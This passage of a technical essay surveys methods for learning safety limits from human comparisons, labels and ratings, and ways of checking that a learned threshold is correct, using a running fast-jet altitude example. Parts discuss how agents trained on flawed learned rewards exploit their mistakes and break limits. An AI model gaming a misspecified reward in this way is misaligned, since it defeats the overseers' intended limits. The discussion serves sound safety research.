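$$-\log\sigma\big(C(a)-C(b)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_a\,C(a)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_b\,C(b)\big)$$

where $C$ is the cost, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic curve, and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry term. The other two treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary response exactly on the boundary, whose cost is 0. Nobody has to write that response.

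The same formula works for flights. Give the unsafe flight at 48 a cost of 1 and the safe flight at 52 a cost of −1. The comparison term is 0.13 and the term for each flight is 0.31, for a total of 0.75. Now add 10 to both costs. The comparison term is still 0.13, but the term for the safe flight rises to 9.0 because the model now classifies that flight as unsafe.

After three rounds of training, crowdworkers judged 2.45 per cent of responses to Dai and colleagues' test prompts harmful, down from 53.08 per cent. When the researchers used only the output of a safe-or-unsafe classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less. The safe-or-unsafe labels show where the boundary is, and the comparisons show which of two responses on the same side of it is safer.

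Crowdworkers agreed with each other somewhat more often when they judged safety and helpfulness separately. They agreed on 66.5 per cent of safety judgements and 69.0 per cent of helpfulness judgements, but on only 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. Pilots might also answer more consistently if asked which of two flights is safer instead of which is better.

The cost model predicted the safety labels more accurately than it predicted the rankings. In the first round, it got 95.6 per cent of labels and 74.5 per cent of rankings right. Its accuracy on labels was about 85 per cent in the next two rounds, perhaps because the researchers had begun to add prompts designed to provoke harmful responses.

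*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the comparisons outweigh the labels. Six responses to one prompt have only six labels but form 15 pairs, and each comparison pushes up the cost of the less safe response even if both are harmless. In one of the paper's examples, the *Safe RLHF* cost model rated a safe response about a jailbreak scene in a book as unsafe. But the formula includes both labels in every pair, so six responses contribute 30 label terms and 15 comparison terms. The model can also satisfy both kinds of term by giving two safe responses costs of −1 and −3. A stronger argument for the criticism is that repeating the same six labels adds no information about where the boundary lies.

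A more serious problem for a hard limit comes after the cost model is trained. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of 0 or less, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. This allows a response with a cost of 2 if another has a cost of −3. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation".

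### When the average cost comes out too low

Li and colleagues found another problem with averages. Accidents tend to cause more accidents, so a few trajectories have very high costs. Suppose a robot has no collisions in nine trials and 300 in the tenth. Its average is 30, which breaks a limit of 20. A Bradley-Terry cost model might give the nine safe trials a cost of −1 each and the bad one a cost of 5. These costs rank and classify all ten trials correctly, but they average −0.4, so the robot appears to comply.

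According to Li and colleagues, the Bradley-Terry model tends to produce roughly symmetric costs like these, which understate the rare disasters. Their remedy starts from the same comparisons and labels as *Safe RLHF* and adds a "dead zone". For an unsafe trajectory, the label term becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(C-\delta\big)$$

so training pushes the cost well above $\delta$ instead of just above 0. With $\delta$ = 1, an unsafe trajectory whose cost is already 0.5 gets an upward push of 0.62 instead of 0.38. If the bad trial's cost rose from 5 to 10, the average in the example would be 0.1 and the violation would show. Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone raises the costs of unsafe trajectories. The proof doesn't show that the costs will match the true ones, which depends on choosing a suitable $\delta$.

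They also add a signal-to-noise term,

$$-\zeta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(C)}{H}$$

where $\operatorname{Var}(C)$ is the variance of the learned costs, $H$ is the entropy of the comparison answers and $\zeta$ (zeta) sets the strength of the term. This rewards the model for spreading its costs out, because an agent learns slowly from a cost that hardly changes.

The main tests used six simulated robot tasks. In three, a robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit, and each step above the limit added 1 to the cost. In the other three, a robot had to reach a goal, push a box or press a button, and each collision added 1 to the cost. The table shows the average cost per trial. The method without the two additions learns costs as *Safe RLHF* does. RLSF is an earlier method that learns a yes-or-no cost for each step.

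| Task | Permitted average | Agent given the true cost | Li and colleagues | Without the additions | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (speed) | 5 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Walker2d (speed) | 5 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Humanoid (speed) | 5 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 27.0 | 8.2 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 34.9 | 41.9 | 20.1 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 4.3 |

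The new method stayed within the permitted average on all six tasks, while the version without the additions exceeded it on five. RLSF was the safest but often earned low returns. On the Goal task, its return was 5.8, compared with 23.4 for the new method.

Prediction accuracy was a poor guide to these results. On the Button task, the version without the additions had far more collisions than the new method, even though it predicted 82 per cent of answers correctly and the new method 80 per cent. Most of the safety gain came from the dead zone. On the Goal task, the average cost was 28.1 with no dead zone, 18.5 with $\delta$ = 1 and 16.5 with $\delta$ = 2. Leaving out the signal-to-noise term barely changed the final cost but lowered the return from 23.4 to 20.7.

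An agent that complies in the HalfCheetah task still breaks the speed limit for almost five steps per trial. A minimum altitude would need a permitted average of 0, which Li and colleagues didn't test. They report average costs, not the share of trials that went over the limit, so the results don't show how the violations were distributed.

The method also needed a lot of feedback, with a budget of 20,000 queries for each robot task: 18,000 from recorded trajectories and 2,000 during the agent's training. If each query produced one comparison and two safety labels, as the format of the dataset suggests, each task required 60,000 answers. A person taking four seconds per answer would need about 67 hours per task. In the experiments, an oracle gave the answers using the true cost and the true limit.

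Without the 2,000 later queries, the average cost on the Goal task was 22.7, above the permitted 20. During this stage, the program adjusts $\delta$ so that the share of trajectories it classifies as unsafe matches the share the labeller calls unsafe. This suits a real task, where nobody knows the true costs, but it relies on correct labels. If the labeller missed half the violations, the program would underestimate the unsafe share too.

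Li and colleagues also reversed some of the comparison answers at random. With 10 per cent reversed, the costs their method learned in the Goal task were still closer to the true distribution than those from the plain Bradley-Terry model, but with 30 per cent reversed they were slightly further away. In a small test on language models using the human answers from *Safe RLHF*, an AI judge preferred the new method's responses for harmlessness 82.1 per cent of the time, compared with 76.5 per cent for *Safe RLHF*.

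### What a crowd agrees on

Labellers who want different things may still agree on a safety limit. One pilot might like to follow closely and another to hang back, but both will mark down a flight that goes too low. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* uses this agreement to learn safe behaviour from ordinary comparisons, without safety labels.

It assumes that each person's reward is the sum of a personal part and a shared part, which is $-K$ for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. Everyone will prefer every safe trajectory to every unsafe one if

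$$K > 2L \times r_{\max}$$

where $L$ is the number of steps and $r_{\max}$ is the largest personal reward or penalty for a single step. For a 20-step flight and personal rewards of up to 30 points per step, $K$ has to be above 1,200. Given unlimited comparisons, the learned reward function will then also rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

Adding this learned reward to the reward for a new task would also give the agent the crowd's personal preferences. If most of the comparisons come from people who like to fly slowly, the agent will be slow as well as safe. The paper therefore combines behaviours instead of rewards. The program infers what kind of person someone is from 16 of their comparisons. It learns one behaviour for each kind, then trains a second program to switch between these behaviours to do the new task. Since each behaviour avoids what everyone dislikes, the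 combination should avoid it too.

In six simulated tasks, the paper's two versions of the method reduced violations to an average of 2 and 3 per cent of the level for agents that ignored safety, and kept more than 90 per cent of the task performance of a method that knew the safety rule. In two of the tasks, the limit was a position that the robot must not pass, much like a minimum altitude, and the trained agents had no violations. The penalty was only 10, because larger values made it hard for agents to explore. This is too small to guarantee that the simulated people agree, since in one task their personal rewards for two 64-step clips could differ by up to 64 points.

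None of this reduces the number of questions needed. The program used 80,000 comparisons for each of two or four personal goals, or 160,000 or 320,000 in total, all from simulated people. Using fewer comparisons harmed safety but had little effect on task performance. We would expect this if each comparison tends to reveal less about a limit than about the task.

Shrinking the sets of 16 also harmed safety, even when the total stayed the same. With only a few comparisons from one person, the program may wrongly infer that the person likes an unsafe trajectory when they only chose it over a more dangerous one. A larger set is more likely to include a safe trajectory that the person prefers to both. The data also had to contain plenty of unsafe behaviour, which came from agents that spent half of their training without the safety penalty.

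When the simulated people judged safety alone, adding the learned reward to the task reward worked about as well as knowing the rule. A designer who can ask "which is safer?" has little reason to infer the answer from a crowd's overall preferences. The crowd method is most useful for comparisons already collected for another purpose. It also doesn't produce a cut-off that anyone could read, or build into another system.

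### Ratings that mark a region to avoid

Ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" give a program some warning before it reaches a limit. *ROIAL* (2020) used ratings like these, together with comparisons, to learn how people like to walk in a powered exoskeleton, where a bad trial is unpleasant for the wearer. The program treats the lowest category as a "region of avoidance", estimates where it begins, and concentrates on learning preferences outside it. A three-category rating provides up to 1.58 bits of information, while a comparison provides at most 1.

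*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a thesis that includes the same method, reports that the experiments covered three non-disabled users and four adjustable features of the walking pattern. The resulting maps showed where the users agreed and disagreed. This evidence comes from people rather than an oracle, but three users are too few to establish how reliably ratings locate a boundary.

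For the altitude limit, a middle category can reduce the number of unsafe flights. The binary search for a limit of 50 took six answers, but two of its test flights went below the limit. A more cautious search that starts at 980 and comes down 20 units at a time would have only one unsafe flight, at 40, but it would need 48 answers. If the pilot calls anything between 50 and 150 "neutral", the search can start at 900 and come down 100 units at a time until the first "neutral", at 100, and then in steps of 20. It reaches 40 after 12 answers, again with only one unsafe flight. This works only if the neutral band is wide enough. If the band covered only 50 to 70, the search would go straight from 100 to 0.

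### Rules about time

Some limits concern the order and duration of events, such as "if the jet drops below 60, it must be back above 60 within three steps". A reward tree that tests one step at a time can't express this rule unless someone adds a feature that counts the low steps. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, can express it directly. The designer writes the form of the rule and the program fills in the cut-offs, here 60 and 3. With 50 possible altitudes and 10 possible durations, there are 500 versions of the rule, so nine error-free answers could identify the right one if each answer halved the list. With eight possible forms, each with 500 versions, it would take 12 such answers.

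Comparisons can fill in a cut-off only if the labeller judges in the right way. Programs often score a flight by its margin, meaning how far it stays from breaking the rule. For the rule "altitude is always at least $c$", the margin is

$$\min_t\,(h_t - c)$$

or the lowest altitude minus $c$. Flights with lowest points of 52 and 48 have margins of 2 and −2 if $c$ is 50, and 12 and 8 if $c$ is 40. The difference is 4 either way. A labeller who judges by margin therefore gives the same answers whatever the limit is, and no number of comparisons will reveal it.

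Adding a second requirement only partly solves this. If the jet must also stay at least $d$ units from the other jet, a flight's overall margin is the smaller of its two margins, and comparisons can reveal the difference between $c$ and $d$ but not either value. If the labeller cares only whether a flight obeys the rule, comparisons can reveal the cut-off $c$, because the flight at 52 beats the one at 48 only if $c$ lies between them. Labelling individual flights as safe or unsafe also reveals the cut-off, without requiring a pair.

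### Questions, unsafe examples and knowledge

These methods require different things from the labeller. The small numbers in the table are calculated for a labeller who makes no errors and a rule whose form is known. The large numbers are the amounts researchers used in simulations of harder tasks, and smaller amounts might have been enough.

| Feedback | Questions | Unsafe examples | What the labeller must know |
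|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | 1 | none | the feature and the cut-off |
| Comparisons, random pairs (fast jet) | 1,000 | 4 flights in the low-altitude leaf | which flight is better overall |
| Safety labels, binary search | 6 | 2 | whether a flight is acceptable |
| Comparisons and labels (Li and colleagues) | 20,000 queries | some, number not reported | which is safer, and whether each is acceptable |
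| Crowd comparisons | 160,000–320,000 | many | only their own preference |
| Three-way ratings, cautious search | 12 | 1 | what is bad and what is getting close |
| Temporal-logic rule with two cut-offs | 9 | some | whether a flight obeys the rule |

The program tends to need more examples, including unsafe ones, when the labeller knows less. If a pilot can name the feature but not the number, a few labels can supply the number. If nobody can show the labeller an unsafe flight, even in a simulator, the main options left are to have someone state the rule or to infer it from safe demonstrations, which requires a known reward function.

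## How can one check that a threshold has been learned?

The usual way to check a learned reward function is to hold back some comparisons during training and count how many of their answers the function predicts correctly. This is a poor way to check a threshold, because few of the answers depend on the threshold.

### A high score without the limit

If 2 per cent of flights go below 50, about 39 of 1,000 random test pairs will contain one flight that crossed the limit and one that didn't. In most of these pairs, the low flight is probably also worse in other ways, so a reward function with no altitude penalty might still get 31 of the 39 right.

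| Reward function | Other 961 pairs | 39 crossing pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the altitude limit | 941 right | 39 right | 98.0% |
| Lacks the limit | 941 right | 31 right | 97.2% |
| Lacks the limit, judges distance better | 951 right | 31 right | 98.2% |

A designer who picks the most accurate of the three gets one that lets the agent fly low whenever it gains by doing so.

Accuracy is a weak guide in practice too. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained each of four small language models with 13 reward models, and used another reward model to stand in for the truth. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. They also tried a more forgiving measure, which ignores a wrong ranking if the worse response still scores below the language model's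 current average, since training will generally not favour such a response. The correlation was usually higher with this measure, but still below 0.4.

### Why a small error can cause a large loss

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied when a low average error guarantees low regret, meaning that an agent trained on the learned reward loses little true return. If every situation and action has some chance of appearing in the data, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But they showed that for any fixed error, however small, there are datasets where a reward function with that error can lead to large regret. This happens when some bad behaviour is so rare in the data that the reward function can misjudge it without exceeding that error. They found similar problems when training includes a penalty for straying from the original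 behaviour.

For the jet, suppose the designer accepts an average error of 0.1 per cent of the full range of rewards. If fewer than one recorded step in 1,000 is below 50, a reward function could pass even if it gave low flight the highest reward, which would make the agent fly low all the time.

Later work puts the condition into a formula. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove for language models that

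$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\beta}{2}\; C\; \operatorname{Var}(h - r)$$

where $h$ is the true reward, $r$ is the learned one, and the variance of their difference is measured on a set of examples. Here $\beta$ is how hard training pushes the model towards high reward. $C$ is the coverage factor, the largest ratio between how often a trained model could produce an output and how often that output appears in the examples. The variance can be tiny while $C$ is enormous.

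Their worked case has one good output, with a reward of 0, and $K$ bad ones, which have a true reward of −1 but a positive learned reward. If the learned reward is +1, $K$ is 100, and the original model produces a bad output once in 1,000 times, the average squared error is only 0.004. But after training with $\beta$ = 10, the model produces a bad output 96 per cent of the time.

Suppose an expert checks outputs, and each check corrects the reward of that output alone. By the formulas in the paper, after 71,000 checks of the original model's outputs, the retrained model will still, with 95 per cent probability, produce bad outputs at least 73 per cent of the time. About 1,540 checks are enough if the expert instead sees outputs from a model already trained on the faulty reward, with extra weight on the rarer ones. A reward tree would need fewer checks in both cases, because correcting one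 low step also corrects others in the same leaf. But the most revealing test flights are still those of an agent trained on the learned reward, because training leads the agent to exploit the reward function's mistakes.

Shang and colleagues reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that errors about outputs the original model rarely produces do little harm. Their proof covers a limited period of training, and how rare the outputs must be depends exponentially on the length of that period. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that training continues until it reaches the best result for a given $\beta$. Their analysis is probably the safer guide for the fast-jet planner, which runs a new search for high reward at every step.

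In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) also use coverage to convert prediction error into regret. They count only errors in the predicted differences between actions in the same situation, because adding the same constant to the predictions for all those actions changes no decision.

A designer who has the true reward, as in an oracle experiment, could compare the learned reward with it directly. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a distance for this, EPIC, which ignores differences that never change the best behaviour. They proved that a small distance limits regret. *STARC* (2023) argues that this is the wrong kind of guarantee because the limit depends on the overall size of the rewards, not on how much return an agent could gain or lose. Any such distance is also a single number, which a rare altitude penalty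 may barely affect.

### Sweeping the altitude

A more direct test is to take one recorded step, change its altitude from 40 to 60 in small increments, keep the other 29 features fixed, and plot the learned reward. If the model has learned the limit correctly, the reward drops at 50. The plot shows where the drop is, how large it is, and whether it is sudden or gradual.

The drop in reward can depend on the other features, so one plot isn't enough. The designer can compare the reward at 51 with the reward at 49 for each of the 4,000 steps in the run. Suppose the drop is 30 points for 3,600 steps and 0 for the other 400. The average drop of 27 looks convincing, but in a tenth of the situations the agent can cross the limit without losing any reward. The gap that Bewley and colleagues suspected in their tree would show up as steps with no drop.

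Sweeping one feature while holding the others fixed can describe an impossible flight. The fast-jet features include the distance between the jets, their horizontal distance and their difference in height. If the horizontal distance is 30 and the height difference is 40, the distance between the jets must be 50, so it can't vary alone. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that learned rewards are unreliable on physically impossible steps, because the training data contained nothing like them. Altitude is safe to sweep here, since lowering both jets together leaves the other features unchanged. To sweep distance, the designer should move the jets in the simulator and recalculate every feature.

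Sweeps also show when a learned reward depends on features that shouldn't matter. Tien and colleagues measured how their learned reward responded to small changes in each feature. In the reaching task, it rose with the speed of one of the arm's joints, which explains the spinning. However, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), which examined rewards with similar methods, notes that some of the faults these methods detect may not stop an agent from succeeding.

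If the reward function is a tree, the designer can read it instead of sampling it. Each leaf covers a range of altitudes, and a leaf that includes both 49 and 51 gives them the same reward. With 17 leaves, the designer can list in a few minutes every leaf that spans the limit of 50 and every leaf below it with a suspiciously high reward. Bewley and colleagues also used the tree's rules to explain single flights. For flight 191, the predicted reward rises over the first 16 steps as the jet closes in, then falls sharply when the jet drops below 50, in line with the oracle's scores.

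### Test pairs on both sides of the limit

The designer can also build test pairs whose correct ranking depends on the cut-off and keep them out of training. In each pair below, the flights differ in altitude at one step, and the lower flight does better on distance. The true cut-off is 50 and the true penalty is 100, so the higher flight is better in the first three pairs and the lower flight is better in the last.

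| Learned reward | 49 or 51, advantage 5 | 49 or 51, advantage 30 | 30 or 51, advantage 30 | 55 or 70, advantage 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off 50, drop 100 | right | right | right | right |
| Cut-off 50, drop 10 | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Cut-off 40, drop 100 | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Cut-off 60, drop 100 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| No altitude rule | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |

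Each fault produces its own pattern of mistakes, which an overall score would hide. The designer should therefore report the score for each kind of pair separately, much as Park and Collins grouped their test pairs by the true difference in reward. For a limit, grouping by the difference in altitude makes more sense, because the penalty is 100 whether the low flight is at 49 or at 30. The pairs should also start from many different situations. If the reward function gets 59 out of 59 randomly chosen pairs of one kind right, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that it gets at least 95 per cent of such pairs right.

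With human labellers, the test should display the altitude, or a crossing that the labeller misses will count against a correct reward function.

### How short can the test be?

*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) asks how few questions are needed to establish that a robot will behave as a person wants, like a driving test for machines. Its main result assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it always does what is best by its own reward function, and that its reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the person's. Let $w'$ be the robot's weights. The robot is aligned if, in every situation $s$,

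$$w' \cdot \big(\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)\big) > 0$$

for each action $a$ that is best for the person and each action $b$ that isn't. $\Phi$ is the total of each feature that the robot can expect to accumulate after taking that action. Each inequality is a possible test question, and many are redundant because others imply them. The ones that remain form the test, and a robot that passes them all is aligned in that environment. The questions can be about the robot's weights, its rewards or its preferences between trajectories.

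Suppose a robot's only choices are whether to fly one low step to save 30, 60, 90 or 460 points of distance. The person's penalty for a low step is 100, so they want the robot to refuse the first three and accept the last. A robot that refuses at 90 will also refuse at 30 and 60, so two questions, one at 90 and one at 460, are enough to check it. Any penalty between 90 and 460 would lead the robot to make the same choices.

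The paper tested the idea on gridworlds, which are simple maps made of squares, and on simulated driving. Panigrahi and Patnaik, in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, reproduced the method and extended it to gridworlds where the reward is not a weighted sum of the features. They report high accuracy, with few false positives or false negatives, using a minimal number of questions.

Assuming shared features is demanding when the threshold is unknown, because "steps below 50" must already be one of them. If the robot's feature instead counts steps below 40 and the test flights dip to 35, the robot answers both questions correctly but then flies at 45, below the real limit. The short test checks how much weight the robot gives a known limit, so the sweep or the pairs at 49 and 51 are still needed to check where the robot places the limit.

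### Counting violations

Even with a correct reward function, the agent may fly incorrectly, so the designer also has to watch it fly. The fast-jet agent had eight violations in 500 test flights, a rate of 1.6 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.1 per cent.

Flights without a violation only put an upper bound on the violation rate. If violations happen at a rate of $q$, it takes about $3/q$ flights to be 95 per cent sure of seeing one, so 500 flights without a violation are still consistent with a rate of about 0.6 per cent, or one flight in 167. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 flights if none breaks the limit, about 47,000 if one does, and about 63,000 if two do. That many flights may be practical in a simulator, but hardly with real jets.

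Ordinary test flights may also give the agent no reason to go low. Kalra and Brown exposed their missing position limit only by starting the cart next to it. For the jet, the designer could start flights at 55, or have the other jet fly at 45, so that following it closely would break the limit. Such flights don't measure the violation rate in normal use, but they can reveal a missing limit much sooner.

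All these figures describe one trained agent. The fast-jet agent had the lowest regret of the ten trained, and the other nine might break the limit more or less often. If ten agents trained from scratch all pass, up to 26 per cent of training runs could still produce an agent that fails, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that bound below 5 per cent takes 59 training runs with no failures.

Some of those runs should use the finished reward function to train a new agent. McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can fail when it is used to train an agent from scratch. Most research judges a reward by the agent that trained alongside it. The original jet may have learned to avoid low altitudes from an early version of the tree, whereas a new jet must learn to stay above 50 from the final version alone.

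### Is the reward wrong, or the planner?

When an agent breaks the limit, its flight alone doesn't show whether the reward function or the planner caused the violation. Gleave and colleagues make this point about tests of trained agents in general.

The designer can start by finding a flight from the same starting point that stays above 50, then scoring it and the low flight with the learned reward. If the low flight gets the higher return, the reward function is at fault, because even a perfect planner would prefer that flight to the safe one. If the safe flight gets the higher return, the planner missed a better option. Tien and colleagues used this comparison to rule out poor training in their reaching task, where the learned reward gave the failing agent an average return of 45.0 and the successful one 3.4.

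It also helps to give the same planner the true reward and count violations again. If it broke the limit in none of 500 flights, compared with eight for the learned reward, the difference would be unlikely to be chance. If it broke the limit in three, the difference could easily be chance, and at least some of the violations would come from the planner. Nobody has the true reward outside an oracle experiment, but a designer who knows the limit can add a very large penalty below 50 to the learned reward. Any violations that remain come from the planner.

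Either the fast-jet planner's narrow search or its learned model of the aircraft could have caused its eight violations. To test the search, the designer could make the planner consider more sequences of actions and look further ahead. If violations fall, the search was too limited, but if they rise, the better search is probably exploiting a fault in the reward. The learned model might predict an altitude of 51 when the jet will reach 49. Comparing the predicted and actual altitudes just before each violation would show whether this had happened.
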